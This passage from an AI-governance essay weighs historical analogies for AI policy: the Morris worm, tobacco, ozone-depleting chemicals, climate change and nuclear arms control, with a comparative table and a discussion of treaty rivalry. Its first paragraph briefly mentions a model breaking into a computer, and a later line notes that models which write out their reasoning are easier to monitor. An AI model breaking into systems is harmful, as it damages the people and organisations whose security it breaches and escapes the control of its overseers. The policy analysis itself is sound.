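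An event draws attention to harms that resemble it. After a model breaks into a computer, officials think about computer security, but nothing similar prompts them to think about weaker hiring or fading skills. The response may also be too narrow to address even the harm that occurred. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it disabled or slowed 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted him, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, the weaknesses in the network remained.

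The incidents of 2026 became known largely because companies disclosed them, unlike the problems with Bing Chat, which Microsoft had not disclosed. Companies will have less reason to look for problems if governments punish every disclosure, but little reason to fix them if disclosure has no consequences. Aviation regulators handle this by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes and punishing those who conceal them.

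### What past cases can teach

The California report draws its main lessons from the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. It concludes that early design choices are hard to change, companies may hide what they know, and outsiders should check companies' claims. The report chose these cases because things went wrong, so, like those in the *Late lessons* volumes, they cannot show how often early warnings about a new technology prove right. It also briefly covers successes, such as seat belts, and warns that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco companies.

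In 1979, the National Academy of Sciences published an independent assessment with much the same physics that oil companies knew, and governments still waited to act. This weakens the report's suggestion that independent assessment of the companies' knowledge could have led to better decisions. Secrecy mattered far more for tobacco than in the early years of climate policy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, asked a different question in 2013. It wanted to know how well policymakers would handle the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six ways in which a past case could be similar:

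- The threat arrives at an unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience of it.
- A good outcome needs difficult global coordination.
- Preparation takes careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- The outcome matters to the whole world.

MIRI judged climate change a poor match for AI, mainly because its expected damage was much smaller and would fall on poor people in other countries more than on policymakers. It thought the 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. Many powerful people stood to lose from that crisis, yet they ignored warnings about unlikely disasters or assumed prevention was someone else's job. MIRI took this as a small reason to worry about AI. After only a brief look at CFCs, it thought they might be a case of surprisingly quick action.

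Those judgements assume a danger that threatens policymakers personally. Gradual harm from AI would reach beginners and students first and senior officials last, so climate change is a better analogy than MIRI thought. Wiener and Rowell (2025) also look to climate policy for lessons in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*.

The nuclear comparison has attracted the most research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. Critics object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop and anyone can copy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is fair, but almost any well-studied case could do the same. The nuclear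 case also concerns sudden catastrophe, so it offers little guidance on harms that build up slowly.

The table compares AI with the two environmental cases on six features that affected how governments responded.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Ready within years, often cheap | Expensive for decades, now cheap for much electricity | None for most uses, but some designs are easier to supervise |
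| Producers | A few chemical companies | Nearly every vehicle, furnace and power station | A few at the frontier, many behind it |
| Measurability | Chlorine and ozone measured directly | Gases and temperature measured directly, damage less so | No agreed measure of lost influence or skill |
| Reversibility | Recovery over decades | Warming and sea-level rise last for centuries | Systems can be switched off, but downloaded models and lost skills are hard to recover |
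| Speed | Decades | Decades to centuries | Capabilities grow within months, use more slowly |
| Rivalry between states | Mainly commercial | Commercial, with a temptation to let others pay | Commercial and military |

The ozone comparison fails mainly because it is harder to find a substitute for AI that keeps the benefit and avoids the harm. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but employers buy AI to do work that people used to do, which weakens workers' position. Oversight is a partial exception, because a model that writes out its reasoning costs more to run but is easier to monitor, much as the first CFC substitutes cost more but did less damage. Companies would accept the extra cost more readily if a rule applied to their competitors too.

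Climate change is a misleading guide to AI policy in three ways. Governments have to influence billions of people to cut carbon dioxide, but for now they could regulate the most advanced AI by dealing with a few companies. AI also changes faster. Scientists spent 42 years narrowing their estimate of warming, but a government that waited even four years for better evidence about AI would be deciding about very different systems. Finally, nobody has defined a unit of lost human influence that negotiators could use as they use tons of carbon dioxide.

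The nuclear comparison fails on control because a model is a file, not a physical material like uranium that inspectors can look for. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which is a physical object with few makers, and several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control AI through chips. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), would regulate advanced AI domestically, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol, which combined trade restrictions with a fund for poorer members, than to most nuclear treaties. Its weakness is that a trained model can be sent across a border without any chips.

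Rivalry between countries may be the hardest problem for an international agreement on AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze today's ranking of countries would give China the same reason to refuse.
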